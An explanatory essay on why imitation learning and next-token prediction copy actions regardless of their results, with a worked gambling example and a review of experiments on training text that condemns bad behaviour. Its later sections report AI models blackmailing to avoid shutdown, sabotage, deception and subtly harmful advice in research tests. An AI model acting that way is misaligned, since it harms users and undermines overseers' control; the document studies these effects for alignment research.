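# Why imitation learners copy actions whatever their results, and how outcome conditioning changes that

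## What does an imitation learner see, and what is it scored on?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to act from records of someone else acting. To build a self-driving car this way, engineers log what human drivers see and how they steer, accelerate and brake, then fit a model that predicts those actions from what the drivers saw. Nobody has to define good driving, and the car does little or none of its learning on the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are also imitators because they learn to continue text that people wrote. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their early training phases as relying mostly on imitation.

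Records of behaviour contain both good and poor decisions, and often their consequences. Plain imitation learning copies both kinds of decision, however they turned out. This follows from what the learner receives and which number its training minimises.

### Policies and the records they leave

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), read as "the probability of action a given situation s". A driver who always brakes at a red light has a policy that puts probability 1 on braking there; a driver who sometimes runs the light puts a little less. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of situations, actions and results. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in the trajectory. (Many authors count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which makes no difference when the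 trajectory is one step long.)

The *data policy* is whatever policy, or mixture of policies, produced the recorded actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it the behaviour or logging policy and distinguishes it from the policy one wants to learn about. It need not belong to an expert, or even to a single agent. For *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) collected a million steps of the board game Connect Four from two players, using each about half the time. One plays close to optimally, while the other drops every piece in the right-hand column and relies on the opponent failing to block there, which happens a fifth of the time. A learner that imitates this record imitates a blend of the two. The data policy behind a language model's training text is a much larger blend of everyone who wrote any of it.

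Imitation learners vary in how much of a trajectory they receive. In the standard formal setting, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) adopts, the records contain only situations and actions. Researchers use a reward function to judge the finished policy, but the learner never observes it. Ordinary text, such as a story or a forum post, often also gives the result of an action a line or two after the action itself.

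### One loss for cloning and for text

*Behavioural cloning* is imitation by supervised learning, that is, by fitting a model to examples that come with the right answer attached. The situation is the input and the demonstrator's action is the answer. For each recorded step the model puts some probability on the action that the demonstrator in fact took, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the recorded action probability 1 pays nothing. At probability one half it pays 0.69, and at one in a hundred it pays 4.61. The *loss*, the number that training tries to make small, adds up these penalties:

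loss = −[ log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ) ]

The logarithm is there for convenience. The goal is a model that makes the whole recorded sequence probable, and the probability of a sequence is a product of many small numbers. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. A probability of 1/32,000 is awkward to multiply repeatedly, but its logarithm, −10.37, is easier to work with. Logarithms turn the product into a sum without changing which model comes out best. The logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative, so the loss has a minus sign in front and training minimises it.

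*Next-token prediction* is the standard way of training a language model. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model receives a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is the formula above, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same mapping, with a complete response as the trajectory. The environment is simple, since it only appends each token to the text. Rohatgi and colleagues write out both objectives and identify next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning; *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) contains the same observation.

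The equivalence holds beyond pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the usual stages of building a language model: pretraining on general text, midtraining on a curated selection, and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of how to respond to instructions. All three minimise this same loss on different data. Every token of the corpus or the demonstrated response has weight 1. In fine-tuning, the tokens of the instruction have weight 0, because the model is meant to learn only the response.

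The policy with the lowest loss is the one that reproduces the frequencies in the data. Song and colleagues note that the loss differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and is zero exactly when they agree. If drivers in the record brake at amber 70 per cent of the time, the perfect imitator gives braking at amber a probability of 0.7. To make such a predictor act, one draws the next action from its predictions and carries it out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe imitation this way, as using a model that predicts an expert's next action to choose the next action.

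Matching frequencies is a sensible aim for a learner that cannot see rewards, and Rohatgi and colleagues show why. They consider reward functions that score whole trajectories between 0 and 1. When each situation includes the full history, as it does in text, the most the imitator's average return can fall below the demonstrator's is the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's distribution therefore does as well as the demonstrator under every such reward function. Real models fall short of this. When no model in the class being trained can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, small errors can build up as sequences get longer. Even an exact match only guarantees performance equal to the demonstrator's, which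 is worth little if the demonstrator is bad.

Reinforcement learning scores an action by what follows it. The learner tries actions drawn from its current policy, receives rewards, and shifts probability towards the actions that brought more. The formulas are similar to those of imitation. In imitation, each recorded output changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes that output more probable. The basic reinforcement-learning update that Song and colleagues compare with this multiplies the same change by the reward, and uses outputs from the model instead of a fixed record. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed attempt doesn't change the parameters. A negative reward reverses the change, making the action less probable.

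### Observing and setting

A record of behaviour consists of observations, whereas a system that acts makes something happen. *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, an introduction to causal inference, illustrates the difference with a barometer that measures the pressure in a boiler. Someone who reads a high value on the dial can infer that the pressure is high. Someone who pushes the needle up to the same value learns nothing about the pressure and changes nothing in the boiler. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable x from outside instead of observing it, and is written do(x) in statistics.

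In symbols, p(pressure | reading) varies with the reading, while p(pressure | do(reading)) equals the ordinary distribution of pressure in that boiler, whatever the reading. De Haan and colleagues define intervention using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable cuts the arrows that run into it and leaves the others alone. Pushing the needle cuts the arrow from pressure to needle. Stoking the fire raises the pressure and leaves that arrow in place, so the needle rises too.

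An expert's action can carry information about what the expert saw. A driver who brakes may have seen a pedestrian, so the braking gives an onlooker some evidence that a pedestrian is there. If a model generates the braking action itself, that action gives it no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues therefore argue that a model must treat its own past actions as interventions, and only what comes from outside as observations.

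### The logbook

A small invented logbook lets us compare learning methods on the same data. It records repeated choices among three actions in the same situation. It follows the gambling environment that Paster and colleagues built to test learners that take a desired return as an input.

| Action | Share of the record | Possible results | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | one third | +1 always | +1 |
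| Small gamble | one third | +1 or −6, equal odds | −2.5 |
| Big gamble | one third | +5 or −15, equal odds | −5 |

The record is plain text, one line per choice. Six lines are enough to show every combination in its right proportion:

- Action: safe. Result: +1.
- Action: safe. Result: +1.
- Action: small gamble. Result: +1.
- Action: small gamble. Result: −6.
- Action: big gamble. Result: +5.
- Action: big gamble. Result: −15.

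Each line is a complete trajectory one step long, so reward and return are the same. The data policy picks actions at random, as in the original environment. Nothing hidden influences both the choice and the payoff, so observing an action and setting it give the same average payoff. The big gamble averages −5 in the record, and it would average −5 for anyone who decided to take it. If a learner that copies this record does badly, the cause is therefore not a misleading correlation between the recorded choices and their payoffs.

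Now train an imitator on the logbook until its loss is as low as it can go. Since the lowest loss belongs to the policy that matches the recorded frequencies, the perfect imitator picks each action a third of the time. Its average result is

(1 − 2.5 − 5) / 3 = −2.17

which is exactly what the data policy earned. By the standard of the guarantee above the imitator has succeeded completely, with no shortfall at all against the policy it copied. Yet "safe" was available on every occasion and would have earned +1.

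Policies that earn more than the perfect imitator do worse on the loss. The perfect imitator's average penalty per recorded action is −log(1/3), or 1.10. A policy that plays safe 80 per cent of the time and takes each gamble 10 per cent of the time would earn +0.05 on average, but its penalty rises to 1.61. A policy that always plays safe earns +1 but has an infinite loss, because it gives probability zero to two thirds of the actions in the record. A reinforcement learner that could try the same three actions enough times would settle on "safe".

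Always taking the most probable action, instead of drawing one at random, would not help the imitator much. The three actions are equally common in the logbook, so none is the most probable. If the logbook contained a few more big gambles than either of the other actions, the imitator would take the big gamble every time and earn −5.

The imitator's training data also includes the results. A language model trained on these lines learns to predict what follows the word "Result" too, and a perfect one would give +5 and −15 a 50% chance each after a big gamble. That is enough to work out that the big gamble loses 5 on average. When prompted with the word "Action", the model still writes "big gamble" one time in three.

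## Why does the result of an action not change whether it is copied?

Knowing the payoffs does not change the imitator's choices, because its loss has one term for the action and a separate term for the result. The split comes from the chain rule of probability: the probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Let h stand for the history, meaning everything in the text before the action, a for the action and r for its result. The probability of one record is then

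p(a, r | h) = p(a | h) × p(r | h, a)

or, in logarithms,

log p(a, r | h) = log p(a | h) + log p(r | h, a)

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives this factorisation for agents in general. The factor p(a | h) is the policy, and p(r | h, a) models how the environment responds to the action. If a text alternates between actions and observations, next-token prediction trains both factors at once, without a separate network or loss for each.

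Over a record of N choices the loss is

loss = −[ log p(a₁ | h₁) + … + log p(aₙ | hₙ) ] − [ log p(r₁ | h₁, a₁) + … + log p(rₙ | hₙ, aₙ) ]

In the first bracket, the term for each action does not include that action's own result. The model assigns the action a probability based on the text before it, so the penalty is the same whether the result is good or bad. In the second bracket, the model predicts each result from input that includes the recorded action.

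The action part is lowest when the model matches the recorded frequencies. If the same history precedes all N choices, and action a occurs n(a) times, the first bracket is the sum of n(a) log p(a) over the possible actions. Shifting a small probability ε from action b to action a changes this sum by about ε × [n(a)/p(a) − n(b)/p(b)]. At the optimum, no such shift can increase the sum, so n(a)/p(a) must be the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, p(a) = n(a)/N, which is the action's share of the record.

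In the logbook, the perfect imitator's penalty of 1.10 per line covers only the action. Predicting the result adds no penalty after "safe" and 0.69 after either gamble, or 0.46 on average. A model that is still learning the payoffs has an average penalty above 0.46 for results, which training reduces. The lowest achievable average penalty for actions stays at 1.10 however well the model knows the payoffs.

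### Swapping the payoffs

One can check the claim by flipping the sign of every gain and loss in the logbook, leaving the actions as they are, and training again. "Safe" now always loses 1, and the big gamble changes from the worst choice to the best.

| Action | Average result before | Average result after | Learned probability before | Learned probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
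| Small gamble | −2.5 | +2.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Big gamble | −5 | +5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the real payoffs change in the same way, the perfect imitator's average result goes from −2.17 to +2.17, but it still chooses each action with the same probability. The only change in its output is the text after the word "Result". A reinforcement learner given the new payoffs would switch from "safe" to the big gamble. Deleting the results from the data would also leave the imitator's probability of each action at one third. Its policy changes only if how often the actions occur in the data changes.

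The test edits the record after the choices are made. A real gambler whose bets began to pay off would probably place more of them, and an imitator trained on the new record would then gamble more too.

### Two kinds of consequence-blindness

Training is *consequence-blind* when an action's results do not affect how likely training makes that action. These can be the results shown in the record, as in the payoff swap, where training does not make an action less likely when the text shows it ending badly. They can also be the model's own effects on the world, if training does not reward the model for what its predictions bring about.

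The 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses the term for blindness to the model's own effects, the kind that safety arguments rely on. Its reason is that the training text already exists, so the next word in the document stays the same whatever the model predicts. In the logbook, the result is certain after "safe" and a coin toss after a gamble, so a model that could steer the record would lower its loss by steering towards "safe". Training does not push it to do this, because it predicts each result from the recorded action, never from one it would have written itself. A comment under the post makes the same argument with a toy model in which one value of a first variable makes the second trivial to predict, yet training does not lead the model to predict that value more often.

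Whether the loss takes account of results is separate from whether a model's predictions can affect its training data. For example, researchers can train a model on old logs and give lines with good results more weight. The model then responds to recorded results, but its predictions still cannot alter the logs. If they instead retrain a plain imitator on web text that includes its own earlier output, its predictions have affected its training data, but the loss still does not depend on how the actions in that text turn out. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that its argument partly fails in this case. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which a deployed model's predictions influence what people do and their behaviour becomes data for the next round of training.

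Blind training does not guarantee a model that ignores its own effects once people use it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that historical data contain no case in which the model's prediction changed the outcome, so training never rewards taking such effects into account. Training never discourages it either, because the data also contain no case in which a prediction should have changed the outcome and failed to. What the model does then depends on how it generalises. If it forecasts a fall in a share price and investors trade on the forecast, their selling can make the forecast true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a model could come to exploit this by searching over possible predictions and picking the one with the best expected score. The 2023 post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* describes a test for such behaviour.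 The system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves, in which cooperating lowers its present reward and raises the next one.

A consequence-blind model may still look ahead. Working out the likely replies several moves ahead helps it predict a strong chess player's next move. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that language models prepare for later words, because training adjusts the computation at each word to be useful for the words that follow it. For instance, a model retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location as soon as the name appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The model uses all this foresight to predict the text. If the players are beginners, a model that understands chess better will predict their blunders more accurately, and when it generates moves for them, it will blunder as often as they do.

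### How results still affect which actions a model predicts

The derivation assumes a fixed record, a given history and a model that can fit both factors freely. Results can still affect which actions are copied if they change the record or the history, or if a real network can't fit both factors freely.

Demonstrators often weigh consequences, and their judgement affects how often they take each action. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) built a training set from 32,000 runs of the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm. In repeated choices with uncertain payoffs, UCB tracks the average payoff of each option and adds a bonus for options it has tried only a few times. A language model trained by ordinary imitation of these runs did about as well as UCB. Even a record without results can carry a good deal of information about consequences. *Calculating Mutual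 Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) cites a proof that an approximate description of the world can be extracted from a policy that does well at a wide enough range of goals. It then studies how much information remains when the policy is optimal for only one reward function.

All of this influence passes through the demonstrator's choices, so editing the payoffs in the finished record would not change what the imitator does.

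What an imitator copies also depends on what people choose to write down. Suppose the gambler records only wins. Four of the six lines in the logbook remain, and "safe" makes up half of them, so the imitator plays safe more often than before. If the gambler instead leaves out every result of +1 as too dull to record, three lines remain, two with big gambles and one with a small one, and the imitator never plays safe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the procedure that turns the world into training data a "camera", and a model trained on the data learns to predict what the camera picks up. For language models, the camera is highly selective. As the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2* notes, a lot of training text is fiction or data dumps, so the frequency of an action in text can be far from its frequency in life.

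Word order also matters, because the history includes whatever the text has already revealed. The chain rule works equally well the other way round:

p(a, r | h) = p(r | h) × p(a | h, r)

Zhu points out that a model learns these two factors instead if the result comes before the action in the text. A newspaper article has this order when its headline announces a bankruptcy and its body then describes the decisions behind it. If the logbook's lines began with the result, a model given "+5" would write "big gamble" every time, since no other action ever led to +5. Outcome conditioning is a training method that uses this order.

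In a longer record, each action's result comes before the next action and can show what kind of actor the text describes. Ortega and colleagues treat the task's properties and the expert's intentions as hidden variables that a sequence model infers as it reads. Suppose a second logbook mixes two players in equal parts, a careful one who always plays safe and a reckless one who always takes the big gamble. Each entry shows yesterday's result, without the action, and then today's action. Before reading the result, the model gives the big gamble a probability of one half. After reading "−15", it gives the big gamble a probability of 1, because only the reckless player ever loses 15, so the loss makes the action that caused it more likely.

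A model can learn to change course after a loss if the people in its data do so. How much it responds to earlier results seems to depend partly on its size. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models a list of past choices among ten buttons with their rewards, and repeated the last choice up to a hundred times. They then asked for a next choice that would maximise total reward. The model with 2 billion parameters picked the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when its rewards were low, while the model with 27 billion parameters picked it 14 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the small model's tendency comes from supervised pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the rewards weakened this tendency, reducing the share of choices that went to the most frequent button from 70 to 35 per cent when there were ten or fewer repetitions.

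The formula also assumes that the action and result predictions can be adjusted independently. A language model makes both with the same weights and learns from a limited amount of data, so training on results can alter its action predictions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this effect in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. They write that the imitation loss "lacks awareness of action consequences", and they add training on consequences without any rewards. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the model proposes other actions, tries them, and records the results, such as the error message after entering an invalid date on a booking site. The model first learns to predict these results, and then the same weights are trained to imitate the expert. Across eight environments, this worked better than imitation alone.

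This fits with the derivation, since the final stage still trains the model towards the expert's action frequencies. Training to predict results may simply help the network get closer to that target from few demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues could match or beat plain imitation with half the expert data or less. The combined loss doesn't favour actions with good results, though, so if the demonstrator were reckless, the same training could make the model copy the recklessness more faithfully. Sharing weights can also hurt, because a shared component of limited size will lose accuracy on one prediction to gain it on another, according to the comment with the toy model.

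It is also unclear how much of such a gain comes from learning the correct results. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with a real version of the payoff swap. They rewarded a language model for predicting what would happen after an action, but in one condition they replaced the true observation with one from a different step. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they measured how often the model completed a task at the first attempt when it could see a list of allowed actions:

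| Training | Accuracy at predicting results | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| True results | 57% | 37% |
| Mismatched results | 27% | 35% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% |

Models still showed most of the improvement when they were trained on the wrong results. Che and colleagues found that the trained models weighed more alternatives and repeated themselves less often, whichever rewards they had received. Their training used reinforcement learning and self-distillation, while Zhang and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction, so the experiment does not overturn the earlier result. But it does mean that better task performance is weak evidence that a model is using what it knows about consequences. Experiments on text that condemns the behaviour it shows are a more direct test of whether results influence copying.

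### Knowing a result and choosing by it

A model can understand the big gamble and still take it, because pretraining does not make its actions depend on wanting their results. A person's knowledge of results guides action through something the person already wants, so someone who keeps making a losing bet usually either misjudges the odds or wants something other than money. *Foom & Doom 2* gives an example in which you see Ahmed join a queue and get an ice cream a few minutes later. You have learned what queuing leads to, but you will join the queue only if you want an ice cream. Pretraining skips the step of wanting a result and turns the observation that a word comes next directly into a tendency to write that word.

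Imitating and choosing by results are different computations. To imitate, the model computes p(a | h) and draws an action from it. To choose by results, it would have to predict the possible results of each candidate action, score them, average the scores for each action, and take the action with the highest average. In the logbook, this procedure picks "safe". An imitator trained on the logbook can supply the predictions, but nothing in its training leads it to run the rest of the procedure. Its loss contains no scores and treats "+5" and "−15" as two strings of characters, neither better than the other.

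Zhu describes planning as a procedure that uses a learned predictor to compare candidate sequences of actions, carries out the first step of the best one, observes what happens and plans again. The predictor must be reliable in the situations the new choices lead to. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured predictors' accuracy while an agent was learning in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks. A predictor that stopped training at the start got 81 per cent of observations exactly right early on and 68 per cent later. One that kept training stayed between 84 and 86 per cent.

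Language models sometimes know the better action but take a worse one. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate its value for every option, and then act on the calculation. The model's calculation gave the right option 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model took that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it took the best of the options it had already tried. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in a small grid world where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The paper describes three cases in which the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Neither experiment isolates imitation as the cause, but both show that a model can make a correct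 prediction and not act on it.

The objection is stronger when a model reasons in writing before it acts. Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its own beliefs, using values they inferred from its choices. This loss fell from 0.47 when they forced an immediate answer to 0.27 after the model had reasoned. Written reasoning lets a model compare results step by step, and people have often written out such comparisons and then chosen accordingly. A pure imitator can learn to continue such a passage with the sensible choice, and will do so as often as the writers did. It will also copy the big gamble where the writers reasoned and then chose that.

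## Do language models copy behaviour that their training text condemns or punishes?

People often describe bad behaviour to discourage it. Programming manuals print insecure code with a warning, and safety researchers write about AIs that deceive their makers to help prevent it. By the chain-rule argument, a warning or bad ending that comes after an action should not make a perfect imitator less likely to reproduce it. But real models are not perfect imitators, and people use them in situations the training text never covered, so experiments are needed to answer the question.

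A text condemns an action when a narrator or label marks it as wrong, and punishes it when something bad happens to the person who did it. Either can occur without the other. For example, a novel's narrator may condemn a swindler who dies rich. Experiments so far have mostly studied condemnation or the kind of character who performs the action.

The position of a warning matters too. Suppose the gambler goes back through the logbook and writes "Warning" at the start of the four lines, out of six, that record a gamble. A perfect imitator will begin two thirds of its lines with "Warning" and continue half of those with the small gamble and half with the big one. It will play safe in the remaining third, so the warnings don't change how often it gambles. But if someone starts its line with "Action", it will play safe every time, because no unmarked line contains a gamble. If the gambler had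 put the warnings at the ends of the lines, the same prompt would lead to a gamble two times out of three.

### Insecure code under a warning

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested how warnings in training data affect the code a model writes. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on different data sets. Most sets mixed clean code with material about security flaws. One presented insecure code as correct, and another wrapped it in labels such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Two more contained no insecure code, only prose explanations of the flaws or passing mentions of hacking in fiction and news. A control set had only code written to be secure. Enkhbayar then gave each copy new requests for functions in which such flaws are common, such as database queries and logins.

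| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a warning label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The model trained on warnings wrote insecure code more than four times as often as the original model. It also put the warning in every output, though about a quarter contained no insecure code.

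All six rates of insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the experiment had only about thirty outputs per condition. The drop from 83.3 to 76.7 per cent with the warning would then be a difference of two outputs. With samples that small, the true effect of the warning could be anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. The warning did not cancel the effect of the example, though, since 76.7 per cent is far above 16.7. The smaller rise after prose explanations could easily be due to chance.

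Enkhbayar also made the insecure code a small fraction of the training data, to resemble ordinary fine-tuning. An imitator that matched the overall frequencies in that data would flag only a few of its outputs, but this model flagged all of them. Perhaps the clean code answered other kinds of request, so flagged code was the usual answer to requests like those in the test.

Every output contained a warning, so the results also don't show what the model would write without one. In the logbook, the label at the start of the line separates the gambles from safe play, and anyone who can suppress the label gets safe play. The code model may have learned a similar separation. One could test this by starting its answer with a few unflagged lines and checking whether the rest is secure. Deliberately labelling good and bad text during training relies on a similar idea. The scoring also counts insecure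 code marked "DO NOT USE" the same as unmarked insecure code, although a programmer is much less likely to use the marked code.

### Text about AIs that misbehave

Before language models are trained to be assistants, they are trained on a great deal of text about AI, much of it cautionary. When a prompt then describes the model as an AI assistant, the model has to predict how an AI assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on depictions of misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, makes a model less aligned.

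The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI or about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which took out about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AIs face high-stakes choices. The AIs take the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and other forms.

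The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a typical scenario, the model has to design its successor and could make that successor secretly loyal to the model's goals. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 questions based on articles. They held back another 1,503, based on textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered.

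| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over almost fully to the textbook questions. Adding misaligned examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 51 per cent on the questions they were written for, and did not change it on the textbook questions. Even the six-point rise is hard to interpret as a learned tendency to misbehave. Each question has two answers, and the researchers presented them in both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50 per cent, which is close to both scores.

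The filtering result is more direct evidence about condemned text, because many of the documents the blocklist removed describe bad AI behaviour as a warning. The filtering lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. However, the blocklist also removed neutral and admiring text about AI, so the drop can't be attributed to removing the warnings alone. Tice and colleagues add that the filtered model was probably trained on almost no text about how an AI behaves when the stakes are high.

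The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. Although these documents mention misbehaviour repeatedly, training on them reduced misbehaviour in the model. They also worked about as well alongside the unfiltered text as alongside the filtered text. The AI's final action in a text seems to matter more than how often the text mentions misbehaviour, as one would expect of a learner that copies the action taken in each situation.

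The researchers then gave all four models the same further training as assistants, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on aligned examples still chose the misaligned action only 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, against 34 per cent for the model first trained on ordinary text. But the model first trained on misaligned examples now also did better than the one first trained on ordinary text. One possible explanation in the paper is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to suppress. Timing also matters, since the paper reports lasting increases in misalignment in experiments that moved the misaligned documents to the late stages of training.

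Pretraining is expensive, so each condition had only one run, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance variation between runs rather than the text. The assistant training focused on refusing toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Training aimed at those two risks might have removed more of what the models had learned earlier.

### Which characters the assistant copies

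A model can also pick up bad behaviour from stories about people. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice on everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes abusive, and the helper then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone as before. The researchers tested the model as an ordinary chat assistant on subjects the stories hadn't covered, such as insulin doses and electrical faults.

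The model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with abusive users and in none with polite ones. With abusive users, the original GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of conversations, and a version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent.

Part of the 16 per cent may be appeasement, because a model sometimes withdraws sound advice after an insult as if the user had objected to the advice. To test this, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult has nothing to do with the question. In one, a user mentions a severe reaction to a painkiller, complains that the model's writing is dull, and asks which of two other painkillers to take, one of which is closely related to the drug that caused the reaction. On these messages, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option. A model trained on 2,000 stories recommended it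 in 8 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, did so in 3 to 22 per cent of cases after only 100 stories. So models copy the sabotage, but the number of examples they need varies, and the 16 per cent probably overstates the effect of 100 stories on GPT-4.1.

Nothing in the design discouraged the behaviour. The researchers asked for neutral narration with no comment on what the characters did, and they didn't design any version of the data to show the saboteur being caught or blamed. The result shows how readily a model copies a misdeed when the narrator doesn't comment on it. We don't know how much a disapproving narrator would change that.

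In the same project, the researchers tested which characters have the most influence. They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a helpful adviser and half with a dismissive one who resents being asked. When told not to do something, the helpful adviser starts talking about bees and the dismissive one starts talking about crows. (A second data set swapped the animals, in case one of them was easier to learn.) The researchers then told the assistant not to do something and counted how often it talked about each animal. It talked about the helpful character's animal in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. When both characters were polite and differed only in whether they gave advice or asked for it, the rates were closer, at about 30 and 20 per cent.

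The paper calls this the affinity effect. According to the paper, the model learns that a behaviour follows a particular internal state, and it produces that behaviour in a chat to the extent that the chat puts it in a similar state. A chat with a courteous assistant is more like a story about a courteous adviser than a story about a rude one.

In a cleaner version of the test, the stories differed only in the name of the university on the helper's mug or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 took up the habits of helpers from elite universities in 49.6 per cent of conversations and those of other helpers in 21.7 per cent. But this gap fell to 3 points with one pair of animals when the stories had more description, and it almost disappeared in Kimi-K2.6 at a higher learning rate.

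The affinity effect complicates any experiment on condemned behaviour, because authors tend to give bad deeds to unpleasant people. If an assistant doesn't copy a sneering villain, the reason may be the villain's manner and not the author's disapproval. In that case, a patient and knowledgeable adviser who cheats his clients could be a more harmful example, even in a cautionary tale.

The model also learns habits it does not normally show. When the researchers told their fine-tuned models to be dismissive, the models mostly switched to the dismissive character's animal. Making a character unattractive therefore limits when the copied behaviour appears, but a prompt can still bring it out.

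### Adding reasons to the example

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a related problem in its Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

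Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations similar to those in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on these tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then produced new transcripts with an added instruction to think about ethics and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI also resisted temptation in these transcripts, but it explained its values more often. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

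The AI resists in both sets of transcripts, so the text around an action clearly affects how well a model learns from it. This is still compatible with plain imitation, because the model learns to write the reasons as well as the refusal. In the sample transcript, the reasons come before the decision. When the model later faces a new temptation and writes similar reasons, it predicts its next step from a history that includes them. The experiment doesn't test reasons that appear only after the action.

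Another result is harder to explain as copying an action. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model never has to resist a temptation itself in these conversations, but training on them reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the transcripts of temptations did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The reduction depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

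Anthropic also generated about 12,000 stories that give an AI's reasons through narration, describing how it thinks through a difficult conversation and copes with criticism. Adding these to other training documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. A large set of documents about Claude's principles, combined with positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which ingredient matters, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. All of these are good examples with reasons attached, so they don't show whether reasons would also stop a model from copying a bad example.

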